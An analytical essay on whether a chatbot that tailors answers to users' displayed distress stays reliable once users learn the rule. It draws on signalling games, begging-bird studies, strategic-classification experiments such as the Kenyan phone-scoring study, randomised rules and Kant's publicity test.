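Suppose a gentle answer is worth 3 units of effort to every user, and a convincing display of distress takes distressed users 1 unit and calm users 5. Only distressed users will then display distress. If the answer becomes worth 6 units, calm users will display distress too. When frightened users can get a full answer by masking their fear, a calm message stays reassuring only if writing it takes them more effort than the answer is worth to them.

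A display can also stay informative when it has the same drawbacks for everyone, if some gain more from a response than others. *Honest signalling made simple*, by Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues, explains how this works in Charles Godfray's 1991 model of begging birds. A hungry chick gains more from a meal than a well-fed one, so begging more can be worthwhile for it even if begging attracts predators to both alike.

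A developer could make seeking help take more effort by having users answer a few questions before transferring them to a human counsellor. Those who needed the counsellor most would be more willing to answer. But Chisausky and colleagues point out that begging may also be harder on a hungry chick because it is in poor condition, and a person in crisis may similarly find the questions harder than a calm person does. The questions would then select the right people only if their greater need outweighed the greater effort.

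### Begging chicks and partial honesty

*An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) describes the Sir Philip Sidney game, the biologist John Maynard Smith's simplified model of begging. A child is either needy or healthy, and only the child knows which. The child chooses whether to beg, and the parent then decides whether to give it food. A child that begs loses *c*. Without food, a needy child loses *a* and a healthy child loses *b*, where *a* is greater than *b*. A parent that gives the food away loses *d*. Because parent and child are related, each also counts a share *k* of the other's gains and losses as its own.

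The parent wants to feed only a needy child. Begging is fully honest if it is worthwhile for a needy child but not for a healthy one:

a − kd ≥ c ≥ b − kd

For example, if a = 0.8, b = 0.4, d = 0.3 and k = 0.5, a needy child gains 0.65 from the food and a healthy one 0.25, after counting the parent's loss. The child's loss from begging must therefore be between 0.25 and 0.65.

Begging can still be informative if it lowers a child's payoff by less than that. In a *hybrid equilibrium*, needy children always beg, healthy ones sometimes beg, and the parent sometimes feeds a child that begs. In the same example, if one child in five is needy, a quarter of the healthy children beg, so half of all begging children are needy. The parent feeds one begging child in five if begging lowers the child's payoff by 0.05, but only one in 25 if it lowers it by 0.01. As this reduction gets smaller, begging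 stays just as informative, with a likelihood ratio of 4, but the parent acts on it less often.

Kevin Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger showed that such equilibria arise in many signalling games. They also seem easier to reach than fully honest ones. When Kane and Zollman simulated evolution in randomly chosen versions of the game, partial honesty emerged significantly more often than full honesty did in the versions where begging reduced the beggar's fitness enough to allow it. In *Instability of signaling resolution models of parent–offspring conflict*, Rodríguez-Gironés, Enquist and Cotton found that simulated populations starting at the honest equilibrium of Godfray's model quickly left it.

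Studies of real birds also support partial honesty. In *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* (2025), Parejo-Pulido, Redondo and colleagues took pairs of starling chicks from the same nest and made one beg much longer than the other for the same amount of food. After two days, they found no significant effect on any of 14 physiological markers, so longer begging appears to do chicks little physical harm. In *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger* (2026), Redondo and Parejo-Pulido found that hungrier chicks begged more intensely, but their posture and calls together reduced uncertainty about how long they had gone without food by less than 5%. Begging reliably distinguished only extreme states of hunger.

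These models apply to a chatbot only when a wrong answer does harm, as it can when counsellors are scarce or a user wants an exception to a safety rule. In those cases the birds' solution looks unacceptable, because a chatbot that helped one panicked user in five would refuse four out of five terrified parents whose child had swallowed medicine.

Making distress burdensome to display could be even worse. Scientific American's *Hunger Game* describes a 1997 finding by Bergstrom and colleagues that the burden needed for full honesty can be so high that both sides would be better off without the signal.

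### What a typed message costs

Later theorists focused on what deceivers would lose rather than on what honest senders give up. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved that an honest signal can leave its sender no worse off, or even better off, as long as deception would leave the sender worse off. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *Why are some animal and human signals honest, while others are deceptive?*, nothing prevents different types of sender from using the same signal when they all face the same trade-offs.

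Chatbot users are close to this situation. Typing "I'm terrified" takes the same few seconds whether or not it is true, and deleting it is even quicker. A user who misleads the chatbot mainly risks missing the answer an honest message would have brought, so the honesty of typed displays depends mostly on whether users agree with how the chatbot matches answers to people.

A dislike of lying may discourage people from faking emotion, but it restrains exaggeration more than masking. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models in which people can withhold information but not lie from cheap-talk models. A calm user who claims to be terrified is lying, while a terrified user who doesn't mention her fear is only withholding information. Kim, Lee and colleagues found that people also expect to feel less guilt about deceiving a machine, so even exaggeration may not trouble them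 much.

Reputation could also discourage users from faking distress. *Honesty through repeated interactions* (Rich and Zollman, 2015) shows how repeated dealings can create a penalty for deception that a single message lacks. A chatbot that remembers its users could give less weight to distress from someone who had often faked it. But it would have to find out that the earlier distress was fake, and it rarely learns what happened after a conversation. If it mistook real distress for fake, a person with frequent crises would get less help with each one.

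Users can also ask a second model to write the message. Making a paragraph sound composed or desperate then takes no acting skill, so users differ less in their ability to game the chatbot. In the linear model, an observer can subtract the exaggeration if everyone exaggerates equally easily, but only while departing from one's natural expression takes some effort. Once it takes none, everyone who wants the same answer can send the same display, whatever they feel.

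When only some users have a model write their messages, a frightened user who writes her own may sound less distressed than a calm user who used a model, and the chatbot may be unable to tell which of them is frightened. Some emotional information will also be lost by accident. Someone who asks a model only to correct her spelling may get back a tidy paragraph with the panic removed.

### Displays that are hard to fake

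The economist Robert Frank argued in 1988 that emotions are credible because people can't easily fake them. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarises the theory. Guilt can stop people from cheating when they would gain from it, and anger can make them punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off. Such emotions are most useful when other people can anticipate them. Anger in someone's face is more likely to deter a potential cheat if that expression is hard to produce at will.

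*The emotional moves of a rational actor* (2017) reviews experiments that tested, with real payoffs, whether emotional expressions make promises, threats and claims of danger or hardship more credible. Showing distress to a chatbot is a claim of danger or hardship. But people can believe an expression that is false, so a good actor benefits from the same trust as a sincere person. Frank's theory is also contested. In *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, Ross and Dumouchel (2004) ask how much of it can survive if one rejects the game-theoretic model it rests on.

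Unfakable signals are rare even among animals. Chisausky and colleagues give the example of red deer, whose deep roars indicate a long neck and so, indirectly, a large body and fighting ability. A stag could grow a longer neck without becoming a better fighter, but the drawbacks would probably outweigh the benefits. A display is impossible to fake only if it directly demonstrates the quality in question, like a dance that requires agility and shows only agility. Crying does not directly demonstrate grief, and writing about it certainly does not.

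An involuntary display can still be a poor guide to feelings. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of research on facial expressions by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But how people express an emotion varies considerably across cultures, across situations and among individuals in the same situation, and similar facial movements can express different emotions. A chatbot that relied on a facial expression because the user couldn't control it might still misread the emotion.

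Voice is probably harder to control than text. A frightened person has to work harder than a calm one to keep her voice steady, so composure in speech comes closer to meeting Spence's condition. In text, she can revise a sentence until it looks calm, although severe panic may leave her unable to write coherently. But voices can also be hard to read. In the study by El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, models did little better than chance at recognising how agitated speakers felt.

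A user who knows that her voice affects the answer can also switch to typing. If the people with the most to hide do this, a calm voice will remain fairly good evidence that a user is calm, but a calm typed message will become weaker evidence. A developer could prevent the switch by offering only voice, but this would also stop a patient from hiding her fear when she has good reason to.

### From a report to a request

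Once users know that panic gets a gentle answer, a panicked message may no longer reveal much about how they feel, but it can still reveal which answer they want. Farrell and Rabin describe a listener who "effectively delegates its action" to the speaker by doing whatever her words call for. Számadó and colleagues similarly treat an animal's signal as a request for a certain amount of a resource.

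The mixed group of 1,000 users, in which 60% of distressed users and 20% of calm ones want the gentle answer, shows how much this changes. The figures for natural writing are based on the assumption that, among equally distressed users, how dramatically people write is unrelated to which answer they want.

| | Everyone writes naturally | Everyone writes to get the answer they want |
|---|---|---|
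| Panicked messages | 240 | 280 |
| Share from distressed users | 67% | 43% |
| Share from users who want the gentle answer | 47% | 100% |
| Users who get the answer they don't want | 296 | 0 |

The cue now shows exactly what users want, although it has become a worse measure of distress. This can be seen as an improvement if the developer used distress only to guess how much a patient wanted to hear, because users now tell the chatbot directly. They have also stopped it from privately deciding what they really want, which OpenAI's Model Spec warns against.

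The opposite view is that the policy has lost its purpose, because the developer meant it to respond to people's needs and it now responds only to their wishes. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend may avoid criticism by displaying distress, even though the criticism might have saved the friendship. A suicidal user may write calmly to get a plain answer without being asked how they are, and getting that answer leaves them worse off too.

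Which view is right depends on what the policy was for. A patient's request is a better guide than her distress when deciding how much to tell her about her prognosis, because the information is hers and she bears most of the risk. But a request can't show whether someone is in danger. It also can't justify an exception to a safety rule, because the people the rule is meant to stop can make the same request.

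Panic is also a poor way to request a particular kind of answer, because only some people know that the chatbot treats it as a request. Suppose half of the 1,000 users know the rule and write to get the answer they want, while the other half write naturally. They send 260 panicked messages, and 64 of these come from people who wanted the full answer but whose normal tone the chatbot treated as a request. A terrified patient who wants every number, told gently, also has no way to request that through tone under this rule.

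### Asking instead of inferring

A chatbot can avoid the code by asking the patient whether she wants survival figures. If it then does what she asks, her answer is self-signalling in all four cases, because she has no reason to misstate her wish. A claim about distress, by contrast, is self-signalling only when distressed and calm users want different answers and each group wants the one meant for it.

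Farrell and Rabin contrast ordinary talk with *mechanism design*, in which somebody structures the communication to suit a particular problem. Even a single question needs some design. If the chatbot asks only users who sound upset, showing distress still delays the answer, and people who dislike the delay will hide their distress. If it asks only when the odds are poor, users can infer the bad news from being asked. To avoid both problems, it would have to ask everyone who wants a prognosis, regardless of their tone or the odds.

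Users also need a way to keep their feelings to themselves. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing and will earn more if she is hired before revealing it. In one equilibrium, she reveals it anyway, but only because Rayco interprets anything she says, even a refusal to answer, as naming one of the tasks. Farrell and Rabin find this implausible because people who share a language can make a refusal understood. A detector that gives every message a distress score has the same flaw, because it scores a user who would rather not discuss her feelings as calm. A question about feelings can avoid this by including "I'd rather not say" among the answers.

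A setting lets users state their wishes in advance, while they are calm, and spares them a question at a bad moment. But someone who chose full answers when she was healthy may feel differently after a diagnosis, and many people never change a setting, so the developer's default would effectively decide for them. A setting therefore works better as a starting point that users can override with a sentence than as a standing instruction about how to deliver serious news.

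Inference takes the least effort for users and remains reasonable for small matters such as tone, where a wrong guess does little harm. It may also be the only option when someone is too distressed to answer a question. For survival figures, a wrong guess matters more, and asking takes only a few seconds.

Asking users what they want to hear doesn't reveal how they feel. A chatbot could ask about their feelings separately and assure them that their answers won't affect the facts they get. This would remove the reason to distort those answers, but only if users believed the assurance. Some of the British personnel in Iraq apparently hid symptoms of PTSD despite a similar promise.

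## How users learn the rule, and whether secrecy or noise prevents it

A patient can mask her fear to get survival figures only if she knows that fear affects the answer. Users learned from OpenAI's announcement about routing that a rule existed, but those who complained on Reddit were still guessing what triggered it. To mask a cue successfully, a user has to know that there is a rule, know which cue changes the answer and in which direction, and be able to change that cue.

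Some users will fail at each of these steps. In the example of 1,000 users, 160 distressed people naturally show the cue. Suppose 128 of them have heard that the chatbot responds to distress, 64 of those work out that a flat message gets the figures, and 40 of those manage to write one. Then a quarter of the 160 mask. Of the 200 users who still show the cue, 120 (60%) are distressed, compared with 80 (10%) of the 800 who don't show it.

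| Share of the 160 who mask | Distressed share, cue present | Distressed share, cue absent | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 5% | 8 |
| A quarter | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| Half | 50% | 14% | 4 |
| Three quarters | 33% | 18% | 2 |
| All | 0% | 22% | 0 |

The likelihood ratio is 8 × (1 − the share who mask), so it falls steadily as people learn. If more than seven in eight mask, a panicked message becomes evidence that its sender is calm, because almost everyone still sending one is a calm user who writes dramatically. The early losses are easy to miss because panicked messages look nearly as reliable as before when a quarter mask, even though the number of distressed people who write flatly has already doubled from 40 to 80.

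### How people find out

The most direct way to discover a rule is to send the same question twice in different tones. Two messages are enough if the chatbot always gives figures in reply to flat messages and never to panicked ones.

A tendency is much harder to spot. Suppose a chatbot withholds a criticism from 45% of users who sound distressed and 35% of those who sound calm, which is about the gap that Li and colleagues measured. A user who tries each tone once has a 29% chance of getting a milder verdict when distressed, a 19% chance of getting one when calm, and a 52% chance of seeing no difference. To have a good chance of detecting the gap, one person would need about 370 replies in each tone. Curious users will therefore soon discover a rule that withholds content, but they might not notice a slight bias towards leniency, at least until researchers measure it.

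Rewriting a message also tends to change more than its tone. In TechRadar's *I stopped saying thanks to ChatGPT*, one businessman says that polite prompts work better because they usually contain more context. A patient who rewrites a panicked message calmly may add the stage of her cancer, then credit her calm tone for the better answer. If the chatbot remembers her first message, comparing the two answers doesn't isolate the effect of tone either.

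Most users don't need to run the test themselves, because they can read about another user's discovery on a forum. The people on OpenAI's community forum who described avoiding emotion also told other readers how to do it. News coverage reaches more people but gives conflicting advice, so readers can learn that tone matters without learning which tone to use. Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* suggests that politeness may bring better replies. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, reports a Penn State study in which GPT-4o answered 50 multiple-choice questions more accurately as the prompts became ruder.

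### What surveys show about users' beliefs

Surveys on the subject mostly cover manners. According to TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, about 70% of more than 1,000 people surveyed in December 2024 were polite to AI, and 12% said they were polite in case of a robot uprising. Presumably few of the 12% were polite to get better answers.

Scripps News' *Most office workers say please and thank you to AI* quotes an employee of TripleTen, a training company, who says the most effective users have noticed that tone changes what they get back. But 60% of that survey's respondents said they were in upper leadership positions, so they are not typical office workers. Being polite is also different from sounding frightened, and people may say "please" to a chatbot out of habit. These surveys are weak evidence that users know tone can matter, and no evidence about whether users expect distress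 to change the facts they receive.

Many users have little occasion to learn whether a chatbot changes its answers when they express distress. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, and one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support. Knowledge of such a rule would probably spread first among these people, who are also the most affected by it.

### Acting on a description of an algorithm

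People can change their behaviour within minutes of hearing how an algorithm works. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player to test this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657, excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behaviour.

Participants listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart each one. In the first session, the researchers asked everyone to behave as they would on a service like Spotify. Before the second, they told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long people listened. A third group received no new information. The music player chose songs at random in both sessions, so the groups differed only in what they believed.

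The group that heard about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the group that heard about listening time. The third group fell between them. People who thought that listening time mattered could have responded by lingering on their favourite songs and cutting the others short. Their listening times varied slightly more, but this could have been due to chance. Overall, participants changed how often they pressed a button much more clearly than how they listened.

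The researchers also told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. This half rated 3.6 more songs than the others and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. The effect on ratings was larger among people who used music services more than once a week, who probably cared more about the recommendations. Age did not consistently affect whether people adapted, although younger participants relied more on quick skips.

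When asked about their own apps, around 47% of participants described adjusting their behaviour to influence recommendations. This figure is rough because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the results varied widely. One participant said they had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear more punk.

The experiment shows that a one-sentence description can change behaviour even when little is at stake. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show how quickly people would work out a rule for themselves. Many participants were also trying to help the algorithm learn their taste, as distressed users do when they make their distress more obvious to get a gentle answer. People who want to mislead a chatbot have a different motive, and pretending to be calm takes more effort than pressing a button.

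### Hidden and disclosed rules in Kenya

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports a field experiment in Kenya that tested hidden and disclosed rules with money at stake. The 1,557 participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, similar to apps that lenders there use to decide who gets credit.

In some weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app predicted that they were, for example, high earners. Some participants knew only this, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn. The formula for high earners added money for making calls and receiving texts, and subtracted it for sending texts.

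Without the formula, participants made 4.7 fewer calls and sent 12.5 more texts on average than in weeks with no such reward, the opposite of what was rewarded. With the formula, they made 13.7 more calls and sent 17.5 fewer texts. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, but the pattern held across the experiment. When the rule was hidden, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction, compared with 75.4% when it was disclosed.

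Disclosure also made the payments less accurate. Under standard rules, the typical gap between what a participant received and what they should have received was $3.78 when the rules were hidden and $4.64 when they were disclosed, an increase of 23%. Björkegren and colleagues also designed rules that gave less weight to behaviour that people could easily change. When they disclosed these rules, the gap was $4.13, only 9.3% higher than under the hidden standard rules.

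*Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016) defines the price of transparency as the designer's cost when the algorithm is transparent divided by the cost when it is not. The comparable ratios in Kenya are 1.23 for the standard rules and 1.09 for the more robust ones.

Participants in Kenya knew what the app was trying to detect, but without the formula they did not know which behaviour it used. A chatbot user such as the patient knows what a frightened message looks like, but she may not know whether fear will get her more information or less. One sentence, such as "people who sound frightened don't get the figures", would be enough for her to learn the rule, so disclosure could weaken an emotional cue even faster than it weakened the rules in Kenya.

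The number of texts participants sent was 49 times more responsive to payment than the number of people they called during working hours. A typed display of emotion is about as easy to change as the number of texts someone sends.

### Keeping the rule secret

The results from Kenya partly support secrecy, because most of the increase in error came when the rules were disclosed. The standard rules produced an error of $3.78 when hidden, close to the $3.66 they would have produced in weeks when participants had no reason to change their behaviour.

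But people still changed their behaviour when the rule was secret. They knew that some behaviour was rewarded, guessed which, and often guessed wrong. Chatbot users who suspect a hidden rule may do the same. A patient who thinks that sounding desperate will make the chatbot give her the figures may exaggerate her distress and get a vaguer answer than she might have got by writing as she normally does.

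Secret rules can also leak. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of their 2025 paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight warn that for the most consequential decisions, a rule revealed to some people can spread to the whole market. The 2025 version recounts a Bloomberg story about a scam artist who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approval patterns for several months, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

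Probing a chatbot is much easier than probing that lender, because a user can try dozens of tones in an afternoon. Few users have a motive as strong as $30,000, but only one of them has to work out the rule and post it. Secrecy may therefore protect a complicated rule with small effects for a long time, but a simple rule that withholds survival figures is unlikely to stay secret.

### Answering at random

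A developer who expects users to find out the rule could make it less rewarding to exploit. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies rules that decide partly by chance.

Suppose a chatbot gives a gentle answer to anyone who displays distress of at least 5. Every user values that answer at 3 units of effort, and displaying each point of distress beyond what they feel takes 1 unit. Users whose real distress is 3 or 4 will exaggerate to reach 5, because doing so takes only 2 units or 1 unit, respectively. Suppose instead that the probability of a gentle answer rises gradually, from 0 at a display of 3 to one third at 4, two thirds at 5 and certainty at 6. Each extra point displayed in that range is then worth an average of 3 × 1/3 = 1 unit to the user, which equals the effort it takes, so nobody gains overall by exaggerating.

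Braverman and Garg prove that, under certain assumptions about the effort manipulation takes, the most efficient randomised rule gives people no reason to change their behaviour. They measure efficiency as accuracy minus the effort that qualified people waste on manipulation. Under such a rule, users' emotional displays stay fully informative, but some users get the wrong answer by chance.

One of those assumptions is that a large change takes no more effort than the same change made in small steps. The linear model of exaggeration does not meet this assumption, because small exaggerations take almost no effort in it. Spreading the response over a wider range would therefore reduce exaggeration but not end it.

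The problem is bigger with typed messages. If displaying one more point of distress takes only 0.1 units of effort, the probability can rise by at most one thirtieth per point before users gain by exaggerating. Across a whole scale from 0 to 10, it could rise by only a third. The chatbot would treat the calmest and the most distressed users so similarly that detecting distress would be of little use.

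Users can also try again. Someone with a one-in-three chance of getting the gentle answer on each attempt has an 80% chance of getting it at least once in four attempts. The developer could make one random choice for each user and keep to it, but then two frightened patients who write identical messages might permanently get different information. Braverman and Garg note that the law may not allow identical applicants to receive different outcomes. They also show that a randomised rule is unstable unless the decision-maker commits to it, because a decision-maker who sees everyone behaving honestly can do better by dropping the randomness.

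### Making the detector less precise

A developer can also make the chatbot's reading of users' emotions less precise. Noise normally makes decisions worse, but Braverman and Garg construct examples in which it improves them by making manipulation less worthwhile. Yu and colleagues found a related effect in customer care, but it benefited society as a whole and not the company. Braverman and Garg also argue that restricting the information a decision-maker receives is easier than making the decision-maker ignore it. A developer could, for instance, give the model that writes the answers only a coarse label for the user's mood.

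*Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) explains why precise information can be harmful in a long relationship. In its model, an investor watches a startup's performance reports and occasionally gets a chance to withdraw. A good startup's performance grows steadily, apart from random fluctuations. A bad startup can imitate this growth at a cost.

If the investor rarely gets a chance to withdraw, more precise reports help, because a bad startup has less reason to pretend to be good and soon reveals itself. If the chances come often, extremely precise reports are useless. A bad startup then imitates a good one nearly all the time, because otherwise it would be exposed almost at once, and the investor learns nothing worth acting on. Moderately noisy reports are more useful than perfectly precise or completely random ones.

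In the paper, "transparent" means that reports are precise, not that the investor has published a rule. The startup knows how the investor will react in either case.

The investor in the model resembles a chatbot that remembers its users and can change how it treats them after any message. A user who wants to keep getting full answers has to sound calm every time, and a very sensitive detector makes every lapse risky. In the model, imitation peaks when the investor is about to withdraw. By analogy, a user might write most calmly just when the chatbot is close to classifying her as distressed. The comparison fits someone who confides in a chatbot for months much better than someone who asks a single question about survival odds.

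Where noise preserves the information in emotional cues, it does so by making the chatbot less responsive to everyone. This may be acceptable when the chatbot is choosing a tone, but when it is looking for people in danger, the noise could cause it to miss one of them.

### When disclosure helps

Disclosure can improve predictions as well as damage them. In *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) compare a firm that reveals its algorithm with one that doesn't, when users respond strategically. They find that revealing the algorithm benefits the firm under a broad set of conditions, and can sometimes make the algorithm more accurate. They recommend using transparency to motivate users to invest in features the firm finds desirable.

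Relevant information is a desirable feature of a message to a chatbot, but skill at sounding frightened is not. If a developer announced that questions about a child's accidental overdose should include the medicine, the amount and the child's weight, honest parents would write more useful messages. Anyone could invent those details, so they wouldn't prove that a child was in danger, but they would help the chatbot answer those who were telling the truth.

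Telling users the rule also helps when only distressed users want the gentle answer, because people who naturally sound more or less distressed than they are can then adjust their tone to get the answer they want.

Wang and colleagues find that users may not always be better off when the algorithm is transparent, even if the firm is. In the customer-care model, customers as a group lost by competing to sound upset, and telling more of them the rule would lead more of them to compete.

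### The publicity objection

A secret rule might be wrong even if it worked. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if announcing the principle behind it would defeat its purpose. John Rawls included a similar condition in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which people choose principles of justice expecting everyone to know them. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, so his condition applies to a company's chatbot only by analogy.

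A policy of withholding survival figures from frightened patients does badly on Kant's test because it works only while patients don't know about it. Once they do, those who want the figures will hide their fear, and those who get a vague answer will suspect that the chatbot is keeping something from them. Calm patients have reason to worry too, since they can't tell whether the chatbot thought they sounded calm.

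Henry Sidgwick took the opposing view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). As a utilitarian, he thought it could sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly, and he accepted that this doctrine should itself stay fairly secret. A developer could similarly argue that some patients are better off not seeing a frightening number and not knowing that the chatbot left it out. But that argument depends on the secret lasting, because patients who discover it may stop trusting even the reassuring answers that were true.

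The best reply to the publicity objection is that a developer can announce that a rule exists and what it is for, while keeping some details private. This reply doesn't require Sidgwick's view. Similarly, students know that they will sit an exam and what it covers, but they don't see the questions in advance. Most can accept this because an exam with published questions would be worthless to them too. Kant's test applies to the whole arrangement, including the decision to keep the questions secret, and the arrangement passes because it can be made public.

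This defence works fairly well for detecting danger. A developer could keep the full list of signs private but say openly that the chatbot looks for suicide risk and may respond by asking how the user is. Many people would accept this when they are well, even if they might try to evade it in a crisis.

It works badly for the patient's prognosis. She has no reason to accept a rule that withholds her own survival odds because of how she sounds, and keeping the details secret would hardly protect the rule. Once she knows that the chatbot withholds the odds when she sounds afraid, she can write calmly without knowing exactly how the detector works.

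Kant also warned that passing the test doesn't make a principle just, because someone powerful enough may not need to hide it. OpenAI announced its routing policy, and its users still had grounds to object.

### Users who know and users who don't

When a secret rule partly leaks, some users know how to get the answer they want and others don't. Suppose 160 distressed users naturally show the cue, 80 of them want survival figures, and 40 of those 80 have learned to write in a flat tone. The other 40 want the figures just as much but don't get them, because they don't read the right forum or haven't thought to try another tone.

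Suppose the developer published the rule, so that all 80 knew what to do, and 60 of them could do it. Access to the figures would be fairer, because the number who miss out would fall from 40 to 20, but the cue would be less informative. Of the 180 users still showing it, 100 would be distressed (56%, down from 60%), and distressed users would make up 12% of those who write flatly, up from 10%.

Even when a rule is published and everyone knows it, some people are better able to use it. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th. People who described themselves as good with technology had an advantage of only about 9%, so most of the difference came from something the researchers didn't observe. This means a developer couldn't easily identify the users who need help or correct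 for their disadvantage.

A rule that is the same for everyone can still be less accurate for some groups. Braverman and Garg give an example with two equally qualified groups, one of which finds manipulation harder. The single rule that maximises overall accuracy makes more mistakes about the smaller group, whether that group finds manipulation easier or harder. Adding the right amount of noise makes the rule equally accurate for both groups, and in some cases more accurate overall.

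For chatbots, the smaller group might be people writing in a second language, who may find it harder to strike the right tone. Noise could narrow the gap between them and fluent writers, but some of them would still not get survival figures they wanted. If the chatbot gave the figures to anyone who asked, whatever their tone, these users would only need to ask clearly.

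## Whether a widely known policy can stay stable

Secrecy only delays the moment when users learn how a chatbot responds to distress. A developer that wants to be open about its policy, or expects the details to leak, needs one that still works when everybody knows it. Whether such a policy exists depends partly on what "stable" means.

### Three meanings of "stable"

A policy can be stable in the sense of being a *fixed point*, the best response to the behaviour it causes. A developer who studies conversations with users who know the policy will then find no reason to change it. Stability can also mean that the cue stays informative, so that a panicked message is still evidence of distress. Or it can mean that the developer still follows the policy after several rounds of retraining and after competitors have tried something else.

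These meanings come apart in the linear model, where a user with natural expression η and gaming ability γ displays distress of η + mβγ. Here β is the chatbot's responsiveness and m is half the stakes. Suppose again that η and γ are unrelated and that each has a variance of 1. Once users have adapted, the developer can look for the β that best predicts natural expression from the new messages, using some separate measure of it, such as a confidential questionnaire. That β is the covariance of natural expression and display, which is 1, divided by the variance of the display, which is 1 + m²β²:

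best-fitting β = 1/(1 + m²β²)

With these variances, the same number is also the share of the variation in natural expression that the display explains. For m = 1, four policies compare as follows:

| Policy | β in use | Best-fitting β, and share explained | Error of the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore distress | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best commitment | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
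| Take distress at face value | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

These calculations, and the others below that use the linear model, are illustrative. They show the direction of the effects, but nobody has measured their size for a real chatbot.

The formulas also cover masking, with a negative γ for users who want a less softened answer. If these users balance the ones who exaggerate, the average display doesn't change, and a developer who tracks only the average will miss the problem.

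Ignoring emotional cues is a fixed point when users can adopt any tone without effort and have no natural way of writing. Since the chatbot ignores tone, users may all write alike, and the developer then has no reason to make it respond to tone. But real people write naturally when they gain nothing from their tone, which makes their messages good evidence and gives the developer a reason to use them. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik prove that ignoring the data is never a fixed point in the linear model.

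That result assumes a developer who wants the answer to match the user's distress. Another developer might think that every patient who asks for survival figures should get them. This developer would have no reason to withhold a figure from a panicked user, however reliably panic indicated fear, so ignoring distress when choosing the content is a fixed point for this developer.

### The argument for impossibility

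A critic of distress-conditioned policies could argue as follows:

1. The policy changes something users care about.
2. Users know that it does.
3. They can change the cue cheaply.
4. What they want differs from what the policy would give them.

Therefore, the cue loses its information and the policy loses its purpose.

The conclusion is too strong. All four premises can hold in the linear model while the display still explains, at the fixed point, 68% of the variation in natural expression when m is 1, 40% when m is 3 and 20% when m is 10. The information declines gradually as the stakes rise, and would disappear entirely only if changing the display took no effort and calm users wanted the gentle answer as often as distressed ones did. Changing a typed message takes almost no effort, so the argument applies more strongly to chatbots than to most of the systems economists have studied.

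A policy meant to give people the kind of answer they prefer can also serve its purpose even when emotional cues no longer reveal how users feel, because a panicked message can still be a request for that kind of answer.

Users have little reason to change how they express emotion if the policy changes nothing they value. A chatbot that gives a frightened patient the full answer and then offers support withholds nothing from her, so this policy can stay stable after users learn about it. But even added support can be unwelcome, as user complaints about scripted helpline messages showed.

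The premise that users know the rule is true by definition when a policy is widely known. A slight tendency to respond to emotional cues can last a long time if it is kept secret, but a developer who relies on secrecy has given up on having a policy that stays stable once users know about it.

Some cues are harder to change than others. Björkegren and colleagues found in their Kenyan experiment that people could manipulate simple behaviour, such as the average length of their calls, more easily than complex behaviour, such as how much the length varied. A chatbot could follow the same principle as their more robust rules by relying less on the words "I'm terrified" and more on how a person's writing shifts over months. What people say about themselves is among the easier cues to change. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census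 led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer.

A policy based on emotional cues that are slow and hard to fake might last. But it needs a long record of each user, so it can't help someone who asks a single question. It also works by making it harder for a patient to keep her fear to herself, which she may have every right to do.

The remaining premise, that the policy's aim conflicts with what users want, fails when distressed users want the gentle answer and calm users want the full one. A policy of following users' requests also removes the conflict, because it has no separate aim. Such a policy is suitable when users ask for survival figures, but not when they ask for exceptions to safety rules.

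The argument is therefore strongest against a policy that withholds information from people who want it. No matter how the detector is adjusted, the patient still cares about her odds, can learn the rule from one sentence, and can write calmly with little effort.

### Why a weaker response beats the fixed point

Frankel and Kartik show that a developer who wants replies to vary with distress, and can vary them by degrees, can do better than the fixed point through *commitment*. This means keeping to an announced policy even when the data it produces would favour another.

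Error arises when users destroy information by adjusting their displays and when the developer uses the remaining information badly. At the fixed point with m = 1, the developer uses the messages as well as possible, so the whole error of 0.32 comes from lost information.

Suppose the developer lowers β from 0.68 to 0.59. Users now have less reason to adjust their displays, and the error from lost information falls to 0.26. But the chatbot now responds too weakly to the messages it receives, which adds 0.03. The total error is 0.29, slightly lower than before.

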